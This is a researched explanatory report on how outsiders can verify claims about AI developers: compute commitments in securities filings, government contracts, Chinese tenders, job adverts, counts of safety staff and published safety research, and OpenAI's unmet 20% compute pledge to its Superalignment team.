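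Anthropic owes Microsoft, Google and Amazon minimum payments totaling $269.4 billion even if it does not use the capacity, apart from some adjustments and exceptions. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports "at least $389.9 billion" for the same three companies and SpaceX. That is the exact sum of the first four rows, so it adds the maximum for SpaceX to the minimums for the other three. If Anthropic leaves the SpaceX agreements in 2027, it will pay much less than $389.9 billion.

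The total in Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November was $895.4 billion, including leases and commitments to many smaller suppliers. About $213.8 billion of it was conditional or could be terminated. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its building. Only $69.8 billion of the total was due within a year, and some payments run to 2045. Anthropic left out an estimated $150 billion to $175 billion in payments because their amounts were not fixed. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

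Even a firm commitment is weaker evidence than a delivered chip. The supplier has a right to payment, but Anthropic may not have the money when it is due. Some suppliers are also helping to pay. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's shares this year and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on certain conditions, while Amazon bought about $5 billion and agreed to provide up to $15 billion more. A purchase that the seller partly finances is weaker evidence of demand than one the buyer funds from its own sales.

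In April 2026, SpaceX acquired an option (a right but not an obligation) to buy Cursor, which makes AI coding software, for $60 billion. If SpaceX didn't buy Cursor, it would owe the company $10 billion in fees, so at that stage SpaceX was committed to paying only the $10 billion. SpaceX later signed a merger agreement.

Letters of intent usually bind the parties even less. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced one for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Two months later, Nvidia warned shareholders in its quarterly report that there was no assurance of a final agreement. An outsider who had added the 10 gigawatts to OpenAI's capacity would have included capacity that was only planned.

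### US government contracts

Government agencies publish more about their purchases than private companies do. American federal agencies post contract notices on SAM.gov and spending data on USAspending.gov. Each working day, the Pentagon also announces contracts worth more than $7.5 million. A typical announcement includes the supplier, contract number, maximum value, a line or two about the work, its location, the expected end date and the amount obligated, which is the money the agency has legally set aside so far.

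The obligated amount can be far below the maximum. In June 2025, the Pentagon announced an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI for prototypes of advanced AI for military and office use. It obligated $1,999,998 at the time of the award, about 1% of the ceiling. In July, it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each with the same ceiling. The four ceilings total $800 million, which is the most the Pentagon could spend under the agreements, not what it had paid.

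An investigator can search for the contract number and add up the later obligations to find out how much money followed. This can be difficult when the contractor is an AI developer. The Pentagon used "other transaction agreements", a flexible kind of contract for prototypes, which the public databases have covered less fully than ordinary contracts. Defence contract data also appear about 90 days late, and classified work may not appear at all. Agencies often buy software through resellers, so the record may show the reseller's name instead of the developer's.

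A government purchase is weak evidence at best that a model works, because an agency signs a prototype agreement partly to find out whether it does. The Pentagon gave four rival developers the same contract ceiling, so the awards don't show which model is better. It announced xAI's award within about a week of Grok posting antisemitic messages on X, so an award doesn't show that a model is reliable either. A low price makes a purchase even weaker evidence, because the agency loses little if the product disappoints. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1.

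Repeat purchases by customers who can leave are better evidence. Kahn reports that $13.1 billion, or about 80%, of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to use. Many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, so they would be unlikely to keep spending that much on models that were no use to them. But the revenue doesn't show which tasks the models do well, so it can't confirm a specific claim about capability.

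### Chinese tenders and customs records

Chinese AI companies disclose less to American regulators, but their building projects appear in Chinese public records. Local governments publish approvals for investment projects, and state-owned buyers issue public tenders. These documents sometimes list the number and model of servers planned for a data centre, which American building permits almost never do.

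A Bloomberg News investigation published in July 2025 used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to add up planned chip purchases in western China. It found that the developers of 39 data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai intended to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips, including H100s and H200s. American export rules barred the sale of both to China at the time. The total would have been slightly more than the first 100,000 chips at Colossus 1, spread over many more sites.

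Bloomberg could not establish whether the companies had obtained the chips, or how they would, and Nvidia dismissed the idea of building data centres from smuggled parts as impractical. American officials put the number of restricted Nvidia chips in the whole of China at about 25,000, less than a quarter of what these projects alone required. Either the officials had missed a great deal of smuggling or most of the chips had not arrived. The second explanation is more likely, because an approval costs far less than a chip, and a developer could name Nvidia's products to impress local officials and install Chinese ones later. The approvals, like the requests for power in Texas, are good evidence of what companies wanted but weak evidence of what they have.

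Later documents can reduce the doubt. A tender shows that a buyer wants servers, and an award notice shows that a supplier has promised them. Some public buyers also publish a record of accepting the goods, which is much stronger evidence of delivery.

Customs records can show whether goods crossed a border, but most countries publish only monthly totals by product type and trading partner, and the categories mix AI servers with other computers. A sudden rise in a country's imports may suggest a new data centre or a smuggling route, but it won't identify the buyer. Individual shipment records are more useful. In October 2024, Bloomberg used Indian records to show that Shreya Life Sciences, a drug company in Mumbai, had exported to Russia about 1,100 Dell servers built for AI chips. Each server can hold eight chips, so the shipments could have contained nearly 9,000.

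Few countries make such detailed records available. In the United States, data firms sell shipping documents for goods that arrive by sea, but valuable AI hardware often travels by air, and importers can ask the government to keep their names confidential. Smugglers also mislabel goods. Finding a shipment is therefore much more informative than finding none.

### The cost figure that SpaceX removed

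A company's filing can be accurate and still leave out something that outsiders would like to know. PitchBook reviewed an earlier draft of SpaceX's S-1 and found that it gave the cost of building the first two clusters at Colossus 2 as $2.7 million per megawatt, roughly a quarter of the industry benchmark. SpaceX removed the figure from the public version. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* used it to argue that Anthropic's payments could cover the cost of SpaceX's AI infrastructure in under a month. The S-1 gives the two clusters a combined 430 MW, so the calculation appears to be:

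430 MW × $2.7 million = $1.16 billion, against $1.25 billion a month from Anthropic

The conclusion is almost certainly wrong. The two clusters hold about 220,000 chips, so $1.16 billion would be only about $5,300 per chip, including the building, cooling and power equipment. Nvidia's chips of that generation cost tens of thousands of dollars each. The deleted figure must leave out the chips, which are most of the cost. SpaceX reported capital spending of $12.7 billion on its AI business in 2025 and another $7.7 billion in the first three months of 2026. Epoch AI takes the S-1's 430 MW to cover only the AI servers and puts the two clusters' IT power at 490 MW. At Epoch's usual estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, 490 MW would cost about $18.6 billion, or 15 months of Anthropic's payments before running costs. In addition, about two-thirds of the chips in the original contract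 were at Colossus 1, so much of the rent was for a different site.

SpaceX has not explained the deletion. It may have worried that investors would misread the figure, or that customers would use it against the company when negotiating rent. The public S-1 kept the 91-day build time for the first cluster, which helps sell shares, but omitted the construction cost investors would need to judge how profitable that speed was. Nothing in the published text indicated the omission. Companies that submit drafts to the SEC confidentially must make them public before they begin marketing the shares, so outsiders can compare the versions and look for other deletions.

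## What do job adverts reveal about a developer's plans?

A company that needs specialists has to describe the work publicly, whereas SpaceX could leave a construction cost out of its filing. A vague advert attracts the wrong applicants, so the skills listed are usually the ones the company wants.

In early March 2026, Epoch AI collected the open roles at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) groups these roles by function and, where the adverts' text allowed, by product, but doesn't explain the sorting rules. The largest category at both OpenAI and Anthropic was "go-to-market", which means sales and the work that supports it.

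| Share of open roles | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Go-to-market, a year earlier | 17% | 18% |
| Go-to-market, March 2026 | 31% | 28% |
| Technical help for customers (part of go-to-market), a year earlier | 5% | 11% |
| Technical help for customers, March 2026 | 11% | 17% |
| Research, March 2026 | 12% | 7% |

OpenAI also had 21 adverts for work on its own chips and 15 for a consumer device. Anthropic had none for chips.

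The results depend on how the jobs are sorted. The technical roles include "solutions architects" and "forward deployed engineers", who help customers build AI into their businesses. Another researcher might have counted them as engineers, and go-to-market's share would then have risen from 12% to 20% at Anthropic and from 7% to 11% at OpenAI. The share still rises at both companies, but OpenAI looks much less like a company recruiting mainly to sell.

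Job adverts are also hard to compare between companies. Google DeepMind advertises few sales jobs because Google's existing sales staff sell its models. xAI had 27 adverts for people to produce and label training data, while its rivals tend to outsource that work or recruit for it less visibly.

Job adverts are better evidence that a project exists than that it is a priority, and they are weaker still as evidence that it is nearly finished.

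### Does the project exist?

Job adverts are good evidence of what a company is working on, especially when the job requires unusual skills. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) covers six Chinese developers. One of them, ByteDance, advertised for an engineer to make its models run faster using CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. This suggests that ByteDance runs at least some of its models on Nvidia chips. In another advert, it preferred applicants who knew the Chinese chips Ascend and Cambricon, so it is probably at least trying them. Neither advert shows how many chips of each kind ByteDance has.

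Epoch AI was right that OpenAI was designing a chip. In June, OpenAI (2026) unveiled it with Broadcom under the name Jalapeño. This was an easy test, because outsiders had known about the work with Broadcom since the previous year.

The consumer device is a harder test because Denain and Hutcheson inferred some of its features. One advert, for a "Camera ISP Software Engineer", described imaging for a battery-powered portable device. (An ISP, or image signal processor, turns a camera's raw data into a picture.) Other adverts mentioned custom chips and running AI models on the device itself. Denain and Hutcheson concluded that OpenAI was building something like a portable device with a camera and its own AI chip.

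In July, MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026) described the first product as a screenless speaker with a rechargeable battery and a camera. That description matches the adverts on two features, but it relies on leaks. As late as 26 November, Edwards (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman needs Jony Ive to create a physical AI device* that it was not obvious what the device would look like or do. A month before Epoch AI's study, MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) had already relayed a report from The Information about the camera.

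The camera advert may not have been for the speaker. OpenAI is reportedly also developing a phone, whose main known feature is its image signal processor. Epoch AI treated all 15 adverts as describing one device. If they were for several products, the combined description may not match any of them.

A lack of adverts is weaker evidence. Epoch AI stated in March that Anthropic had no effort to develop its own chips. On 9 April, Reuters' *Exclusive-Anthropic weighs building it own AI chips, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was exploring the idea but had no dedicated team. Epoch AI was therefore probably right about the team, but it would have been wrong to infer that Anthropic had no interest in chips.

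In August, Anthropic confirmed that it was building a chip team, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude*. Its advert offered $320,000 to $485,000 to engineers who had "shipped silicon". By then it had hired Clive Chan, who had helped build OpenAI's chip programme. Executives can study an idea and approach the first few recruits privately, so a project may be months old before the developer advertises jobs on it.

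### Is it a priority?

A large increase in one kind of job advert is reasonable evidence of where a company wants to grow. Later reports support Epoch AI's view that selling to businesses had become a priority. *OpenAI Is Hiring Hundreds of AI Consultants to Boost Enterprise Sales* (Muppidi) reported a large expansion of OpenAI's team that helps corporations build AI tools. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses.

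Wu and colleagues found a similar match in China. Most of Z.ai's go-to-market adverts were for jobs selling to businesses, and 73.7% of its 2025 revenue came from running models on customers' own infrastructure. MiniMax advertised mostly for marketing staff and earned about 70% of its revenue from consumer products. The adverts matched revenue figures that were already public, so they did not predict anything new.

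A project can be major even if it has few adverts. The 21 chip adverts were 3% of OpenAI's total, which implies about 700 adverts altogether, so the 15 for the device were only about 2%. Yet OpenAI had paid $6.5 billion for Jony Ive's hardware startup, a much bigger commitment than 15 adverts would suggest. MacRumors also reports that OpenAI has recruited more than 400 former Apple employees, though not all of them are necessarily working on devices.

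The reason for a priority is harder to infer from job adverts than the priority itself. Denain and Hutcheson take the growth in OpenAI's technical sales roles to mean that customers are struggling to make full use of AI. But OpenAI would post the same adverts if customers were using AI well and signing larger contracts.

### Is it nearly finished?

The chip adverts gave little idea of how far OpenAI had got. *OpenAI Jalapeño* (Shan, Xie and Nanos, 2026) reports that the company began hiring the team in mid-2024 and that its first chip reached tape-out, when a finished design goes to the manufacturer, in November 2025. Epoch AI counted 21 openings four months later, but a team just starting out could have posted the same number.

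A finished design also did not mean that OpenAI would soon have many chips. OpenAI planned to deploy the first ones at the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the scheduled output at the end of 2027.

The device adverts were no better as a guide to timing. Epoch AI thought two hardware and operations posts in Singapore suggested a move toward manufacturing. In January, according to 9to5Mac, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company was "on track" to unveil a device in the second half of 2026, but did not promise to sell it that year. By July, MacRumors expected the speaker to go on sale in early 2027, later than the original target. A company may recruit manufacturing staff a year or more before it has anything to sell, so the two posts fit either date.

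### Why a share of openings is not a share of staff

Adverts show which jobs a company is trying to fill, so a fast-growing team can account for most of them while remaining a small part of the company. Suppose a developer has 1,000 staff, including 800 researchers. It plans to double its sales team, hire 40 more researchers and add a few people elsewhere. If it posts one advert per job and fills them all, researchers will still make up most of its staff, even if most of the adverts were for sales jobs.

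| Group | Staff before | Adverts | Staff after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 800 (80%) | 40 (27%) | 840 (73%) |
| Sales | 100 (10%) | 100 (67%) | 200 (17%) |
| Other | 100 (10%) | 10 (7%) | 110 (10%) |

Sales accounts for two-thirds of the adverts but only about a sixth of the staff, even after all the advertised sales jobs are filled. Epoch AI's figures therefore don't show that Anthropic has more salespeople than researchers, and counting safety adverts would not give the size of a safety team.

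The length of time that adverts stay up also matters when a researcher counts them on a single day:

adverts open = jobs advertised per month × months each advert stays open

Suppose a company advertises ten sales jobs and ten research jobs every month. If sales adverts stay up for three months and research adverts for one, its careers page will show 30 sales jobs and 10 research jobs. Sales will make up 75% of the jobs listed but only half of those added each month.

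Job adverts are an imprecise guide to hiring because one listing for a research engineer might produce ten hires or none, as Denain and Hutcheson note. Openings reflect a company's staff more closely when it grows very quickly. In one early year, Anthropic went from 85 employees to 300, according to The Information. At least 215 of the 300 were new, so that year's hiring largely determined the makeup of its staff.

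### How many adverts lead to a hire?

A ghost job is an advertised post that the employer does not intend to fill soon or at all. Researchers can't observe an employer's intentions directly, and their estimates differ partly because they measure different things.

In *Why is it so hard to find a job now?*, Ng (2024) used job-seekers' reviews of their interviews on Glassdoor to look for ghost jobs, which employers advertise without intending to fill. Ng had ChatGPT label some of the reviews by whether they suggested a ghost job, then trained a smaller language model on those labels to classify the rest of the 269,347 reviews in English. Up to 21% suggested a ghost job. The method misses adverts that never led to an interview, and it can mistake bad management for a lack of intention to hire. In one of Ng's examples, an applicant waited three months for a call and then faced no questions about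 competence, which could indicate either a ghost job or a disorganised employer.

Hiring software gives a more direct measure of whether jobs are filled. Greenhouse, which sells such software, found that employers never fill 18% to 22% of postings in a given quarter, according to JobMentis' *Ghost jobs*. This is close to Ng's figure but measures something different, because it can include jobs that employers wanted to fill. Ng also cites an estimate from the chief economist of Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, that one posting in five led to no hire in 2018 and one in two in 2024.

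The widely repeated claim that one in three adverts is a ghost job is much weaker. Escalera (2025), in *The Ghost Job Economy*, written for a company that sells a résumé builder, compared official US figures for job openings and hires. The government counts openings on one day at the end of each month but counts hires over the whole month. If employers filled every job, the comparison would still produce apparent ghost jobs whenever hiring took longer than a month:

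apparent ghost share = 1 − (1 ÷ months to fill a job)

If filling each job takes a month and a half, the result is 33%. If it takes two months, the result is 50%, which is about what BambooHR's *The Phantom Job Market* reports for the information sector from the same analysis. Slow hiring could therefore explain both numbers even if there were no ghost jobs.

Surveys of employers produce higher figures because they count companies instead of adverts. One found that 40% of employers had posted a job in 2024 with no intention of filling it, ABA Journal reports. A company with one such advert among 500 would count toward the 40%. SHRM, an association for human resources staff, quotes a commentator who suspects that many adverts for unavailable jobs are out of date because nobody took them down after filling the job.

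Ng found more ghost jobs in specialised industries and larger firms, which suggests that AI developers may have at least an average share of them. But AI developers are growing fast and competing for staff, so they have more reason than most employers to hire a good applicant. Ng's definition also includes adverts that a company keeps up to collect candidates for hard-to-fill jobs. These adverts are misleading about the number of hires but still show that the company wants the skill.

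Ghost jobs therefore distort counts of adverts more than they weaken evidence that a project exists. If a fifth of OpenAI's 21 chip adverts were ghosts, about 17 would be real, still enough to show that it had a chip project. Conclusions that depend on one or two adverts, like the one about manufacturing in Singapore, are much less reliable.

### Do adverts predict how a company will perform?

Job adverts have some predictive value for companies in general. Gutiérrez, Lourie and colleagues (2020), in *Are Online Job Postings Informative to Investors?*, found that when listed companies posted more adverts, their financial results tended to improve afterwards. The relationship was stronger when companies were probably hiring to expand than when they were probably replacing people who had left.

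This result plausibly carries over to sales jobs at AI developers, because a company usually expands its sales team when it expects more customers. It is less relevant to research jobs. A developer may recruit more researchers because its methods are working or because they have stopped working, and profits years later would not show which. Averages across hundreds of listed companies are also weak evidence about one private company that can pay for hiring with investors' money.

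### Other hiring records

Three other kinds of record can help to show whether a company hired anyone.

| Record | Coverage | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| US visa wage filings | Jobs for which an employer seeks certain work visas | Up to about five months |
| Archived careers pages | Whatever companies and dates someone saved | A day for daily archives, irregular for others |
| Professional-network profiles | People who keep a public profile | Weeks to months, until people update them |

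An American employer that wants to hire someone on an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers, must first file an application with the Department of Labor. The department publishes the applications every quarter, including the employer's name, the job title, the workplace and the offered wage. The wages are fairly reliable because employers face penalties for false statements. However, they leave out shares, which can be a large part of pay at an AI developer.

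These filings don't cover American citizens, permanent residents or researchers on O-1 visas for people of extraordinary ability. An application also doesn't prove that the employer hired someone new, since the worker may not get a visa, and employers also file for staff they already have, for example when a visa needs renewing. Job titles don't always show which team a worker is on, since OpenAI and Anthropic call many of their technical employees "member of technical staff".

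Archived careers pages show when adverts appeared, changed and disappeared. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* includes a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's adverts, which should make future comparisons more reliable than those based on occasional snapshots. *Coverage roster* shows that Anthropic and many smaller organisations use hiring systems that a program can read. An archive won't include adverts that disappeared before it started, but commercial job boards sometimes keep copies.

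Profiles on LinkedIn and similar networks are closer to a record of staff than job adverts are, and data firms collect them to estimate how many people a company employs in each role. But people write their own job titles, often leave an old employer listed for months, and may keep secret projects off their profiles. Public announcements are more reliable but cover far fewer people. Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* lists 33 moves by 31 researchers between five developers over 20 months. It often gives the month of the announcement because nobody reported the start date. Such a list is no use for counting staff, but a single move by the right specialist can be informative, as Chan's was for Anthropic's chip plans.

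### Google DeepMind's "post-AGI" advert

In April 2025, Google DeepMind advertised for a researcher in London to study what comes after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. The advert, *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research*, listed machine consciousness and the path from AGI to superintelligence among the key questions. 404 Media's *Google DeepMind Is Hiring a 'Post-AGI' Research Scientist* took it as a sign that companies were taking concrete steps to prepare for a world after AGI, or at least wanted to signal that they thought AGI was possible. The article also pointed out that no leading developer had presented evidence of being close to AGI.

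404 Media was right to distinguish preparing for AGI from being able to build it. Google DeepMind would have wanted someone to study the consequences of AGI whether it was secretly close to building it or merely expected it within ten years, and it had said in a report that month that AI of roughly this kind could arrive "within the coming years". The advert therefore barely changes the odds that there was a secret breakthrough. It was also a cheap signal, since one researcher's salary is a small expense for a company owned by Google.

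Later adverts are better evidence that the research was a lasting project. The first version of the advert came down on 25 April 2025. Google DeepMind dropped machine consciousness from the key questions in the second version, which came down that October. By March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Research Scientist, Post-AGI Research* (2026) described a team with a mandate to "map the post-AGI future". The company has also advertised for someone to run the team's communications. The March advert asked for work on forecasting AI progress and on the "hard limits" it might meet. Google DeepMind would have reason to study both topics whether it expected AGI in two years or in twenty.

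## How many people work on safety, and can an outsider count them?

AI developers seldom say how many people they employ on safety, and the word covers jobs that have little in common. At least six kinds of work might count:

- Alignment research: making models do what their developers intend.
- Testing for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.
- Misuse prevention: building filters and closing the accounts of people who abuse a model.
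- Security: keeping thieves away from the model itself.
- Content moderation: dealing with illegal or abusive material.
- Policy: working on safety rules, inside the company and with governments.

A company that counts all six can honestly report many times more safety staff than an outsider who counts only the first two.

### Two counts of the same companies

In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) argued that AI companies invest very little in safety jobs compared with what they spend on making their systems more powerful. She relied on what she called a rough estimate of their staffing. According to *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's summary of the column, she put the number of people working full-time on safety at roughly 373 out of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

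An unofficial September 2025 census of the AI safety field has far lower numbers. Its figures are in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two half-time workers count as one.

| Company | Census, technical safety staff (FTE) | Olson's count, according to Mentat |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | About 200 |
| Google DeepMind and Anthropic | 70 (30 and 40) | About 170, by subtraction |
| xAI | Not listed | 2 or 3 |
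| Total | 85 | About 373 |

With the census's 85 people in place of Olson's 373, the share of staff working on safety would fall from 3.4% to about 0.8%.

Six months of hiring cannot explain a 13-fold difference at OpenAI. The census included only teams working full-time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its compiler estimated the size of those teams partly from their published research, and conceded that this could miss many people who work on safety some of the time.

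The definition probably explains much of the gap, but its effect seems to differ by company. Olson's number is 13 times the census's for OpenAI but only 2.4 times for Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined. If she had applied one broader definition to all three, the ratios should have been closer. Either OpenAI's 200 covers more kinds of work than the other companies' figures, or the census missed an unusually large number of people there. Mentat makes the related criticism that the count doesn't define "safety" and that the average hides the difference between a department of 200 and a team of two or three.

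Evidence at the trial of Musk's lawsuit also put OpenAI's safety staff at about 200. This is only weak confirmation, because both numbers may come from OpenAI's own description of its workforce.

The share of staff working on safety also depends on which total is used. Suppose a company has 200 safety staff, 1,500 technical staff and 4,000 employees. Safety accounts for 13% of the technical staff but 5% of all employees. If the company then hires 1,000 salespeople, safety's share of all employees drops to 4% even though nobody has left the safety teams. Three days after Olson's column, according to Mentat, OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its headcount within the year. If it did and kept 200 people on safety, their share of its staff would fall by almost half.

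### How outsiders make a count

An outsider usually starts with the names of a company's safety teams, then looks for their members on team pages, in professional profiles and in the author lists of research papers. The next steps are to remove duplicates, estimate how much of each person's time goes to safety, and add an allowance for people missing from these sources. The 2025 census used all three sources and described its final numbers as intuitive guesses.

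| Source | What makes the count too high | What makes it too low |
|---|---|---|
| Team pages | People who have left or who only advise | Staff whom the company chooses not to list |
| Professional profiles | People who have not updated an old job | Vague job titles and people without a profile |
| Authors of safety papers | University co-authors, visiting students and people who helped once | Staff who build filters or run tests and never publish |

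The census overcounted in some places and undercounted in others. A reader found one organisation listed twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A researcher at a university centre that the census credited with 25 people thought that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at 40 or more, against 30 in the census. Another noticed that the compiler kept raising the figures for past years after finding people who had already been in the field, and argued that if this continues, the current total is probably 50% to 100% too low.

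Investigators could estimate how many people they have missed with a method that ecologists use to count fish. They make two lists independently and see how far the lists overlap:

estimated total = names on list A × names on list B ÷ names on both

If 60 of a company's safety staff can be found through professional profiles and 50 through author lists, with 30 people on both, the estimated total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. The lists contain 80 different names, so about 20 people are missing from both. The true number is probably higher, because researchers who publish also tend to keep public profiles, which makes the lists overlap more than they would by chance. The method also fails for anyone with a reason to stay off both lists, such as a security engineer.

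### A range for OpenAI

OpenAI is the company with the most public numbers, so it gives the clearest idea of how wide the range can be.

| Definition | People at OpenAI | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time technical safety research | 15 | The 2025 census |
| The same, allowing for people missed | 23 to 30 | Adding 50% to 100% |
| Technical research and governance | 33 to 40 | Adding the census's 10 governance staff |
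| Everyone described as working on safety | About 200 | Olson's count and the trial evidence |

The correction in the second row is based on a pattern across the whole field, so it may not fit OpenAI. Even after the correction, the narrow count is less than a sixth of the broad one. The broad count may not be the highest possible, since nobody has published what it includes. If it leaves out content moderation or security, a company that wanted a bigger number could add them.

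With a range this wide, an outsider can reject only extreme claims. If OpenAI said it had 2,000 people doing alignment research, the public evidence would contradict it. To check a claim of 100, an outsider would need to know what those people worked on, and probably could not find out.

Changes in the number of safety staff are easier to measure than the number itself. An investigator who applies the same definition to the same sources every six months will make roughly the same mistakes each time, so a large rise or fall would be evidence of a real change. But a reorganisation can make the counts impossible to compare. In July 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving OpenAI and that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice-president. After such a merger, a count by department could drop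 to zero or rise to include every researcher, even if nobody's work had changed.

### What the companies said when asked

Outsiders can also ask the companies directly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year and sends them a survey. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, it asked nine companies to name each team focused mainly on technical safety research, describe the team's work and give its approximate number of full-time-equivalent technical staff. It dealt with several of the problems above by telling companies to count each person once, by their main team, and to separate immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's restrictions), from longer-term research.

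Five companies returned the survey, and only one of them gave a number:

| Company | Answer on safety teams |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | One team, the Safety Center, with "10+" technical staff |
| OpenAI | Two leaders and eight subteams or projects, no number |
| Anthropic | Four teams "and more", no number |
| Meta | Names of teams, no number |
| Google DeepMind | Apparently left blank |
| xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral | Did not return the survey |

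Z.ai disclosed one team and described its work as immediate product safety. A narrow definition that counts only longer-term research would exclude everyone on that team.

A company's refusal to give a number is weak evidence that its safety team is small. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest and second-highest overall grades in the index, and neither gave a number. A company might keep quiet because it has only five safety staff and is embarrassed, or because it has 200 and doesn't want to help rivals recruit them. The case that xAI has a small team is somewhat stronger, because the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there and Olson's count was two or three people.

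OpenAI's answer also went out of date almost immediately. It named two leaders, and the departure of one of them, Heidecke, became public in the same month as the index.

US securities rules require a company selling shares to describe its workforce, including the total number of employees where that matters to investors, but they don't require a breakdown by team. A prospectus like Anthropic's is therefore more likely to give the total than the number who work on safety.

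### Safety's share of published research

Outsiders who cannot count safety staff can try counting what those staff publish. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covered 59 posts on OpenAI's blog, 86 on Anthropic's and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index. The study gave only the titles to Google's Gemini, a language model, and asked for the probability that each item was about safety, capabilities or something else. It then marked each item as safety or not and estimated how the share of safety research had changed over time.

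Anthropic's share had clearly fallen, OpenAI's had risen, and Google DeepMind's had risen slightly. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI. But the companies' 90% confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did, so the data hardly support any ranking.

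A reader soon pointed out that the study had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and listed more than a dozen posts that appeared only there, including work on detecting when models lie and on stress-testing the rules that models follow. This omission could account for much of the fall. If Anthropic's safety researchers put more of their work there, safety's share of the main blog would fall even if they were producing as much as ever.

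The Future of Life Institute counted safety papers differently, by extending a hand-made list of research that could plausibly help avert large-scale risks from AI. It left out capability research, papers on hallucinations and the documents that accompany new models.

| Year | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7 | 13 | 2 |
| 2024 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| 2025 | 20 | 9 | 9 |
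| 2026, to the end of May | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 46 | 40 | 28 |

By this count, Anthropic's output of safety papers nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025. That doesn't strictly contradict the other study, because the share of safety papers can fall while their number rises if a company publishes even more about its products. But the increase makes it hard to argue that Anthropic was doing less safety research. In the same table, Google DeepMind has 33 safety papers from 2023 to 2025, roughly 14% of the 233 papers in its index, assuming the index includes all 33.

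Paper counts are a poor guide to staffing, though. Z.ai has at least ten technical safety staff but no papers on the list, so an estimate of its team based on authorship would have been zero.

There is a deeper objection to measuring the share at all. Developers publish much of their safety research but little of the work that makes their best models more capable, since that would help competitors. Suppose a company runs 200 research projects, 20 on safety and 180 on capabilities. It publishes half of the safety projects and a twentieth of the others:

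safety papers: 20 × 0.5 = 10

capability papers: 180 × 0.05 = 9

safety's share of publications: 10 ÷ 19 ≈ 53%

safety's share of projects: 20 ÷ 200 = 10%

If the company publishes twice as many capability papers the next year, safety's share of its publications drops to 36%, even if its research hasn't changed. The study's author thought that successful capability research would eventually be published, after a delay of about six months. One critic replied that frontier developers rarely publish such research, and that outsiders would need unpublished data to answer the question.

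The same critic noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its main language models, which lowers its apparent safety share compared with companies that work on little besides such models. The study's author had taken nearly the opposite view, that Google DeepMind's figure was the closest of the three to the share of researchers' time spent on safety. Both could be right, since the author is describing the whole company and the critic only its frontier models.

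### Scoring companies on their own documents

Outsiders can also check whether a company has kept its public commitments. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which covered "empowering trust and safety teams" and advancing safety research. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and the average was 53%.

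Two of the indicators concern investment in safety: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, and whether it advances safety research. A company gets one point for each if its own public documents contain enough evidence, and otherwise none. The indicators therefore don't measure how much a company invests. A company with five safety researchers that documents their work well could score the same as one with 500, and a company that does a lot of safety work but publishes nothing about it would score zero. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that yes-or-no scores lose information and that companies may keep commitments without publishing any evidence.

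They also excluded leaks and news reports, partly because this treats all companies alike. As a result, press reports of a broken promise could not lower a company's score, and one such report appeared during the study period. The six companies that scored highest all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers. Their high scores may reflect better practice, more paperwork or both.

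### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date to the problem over the next four years.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. That same month, Fortune reported that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. Fortune cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team.

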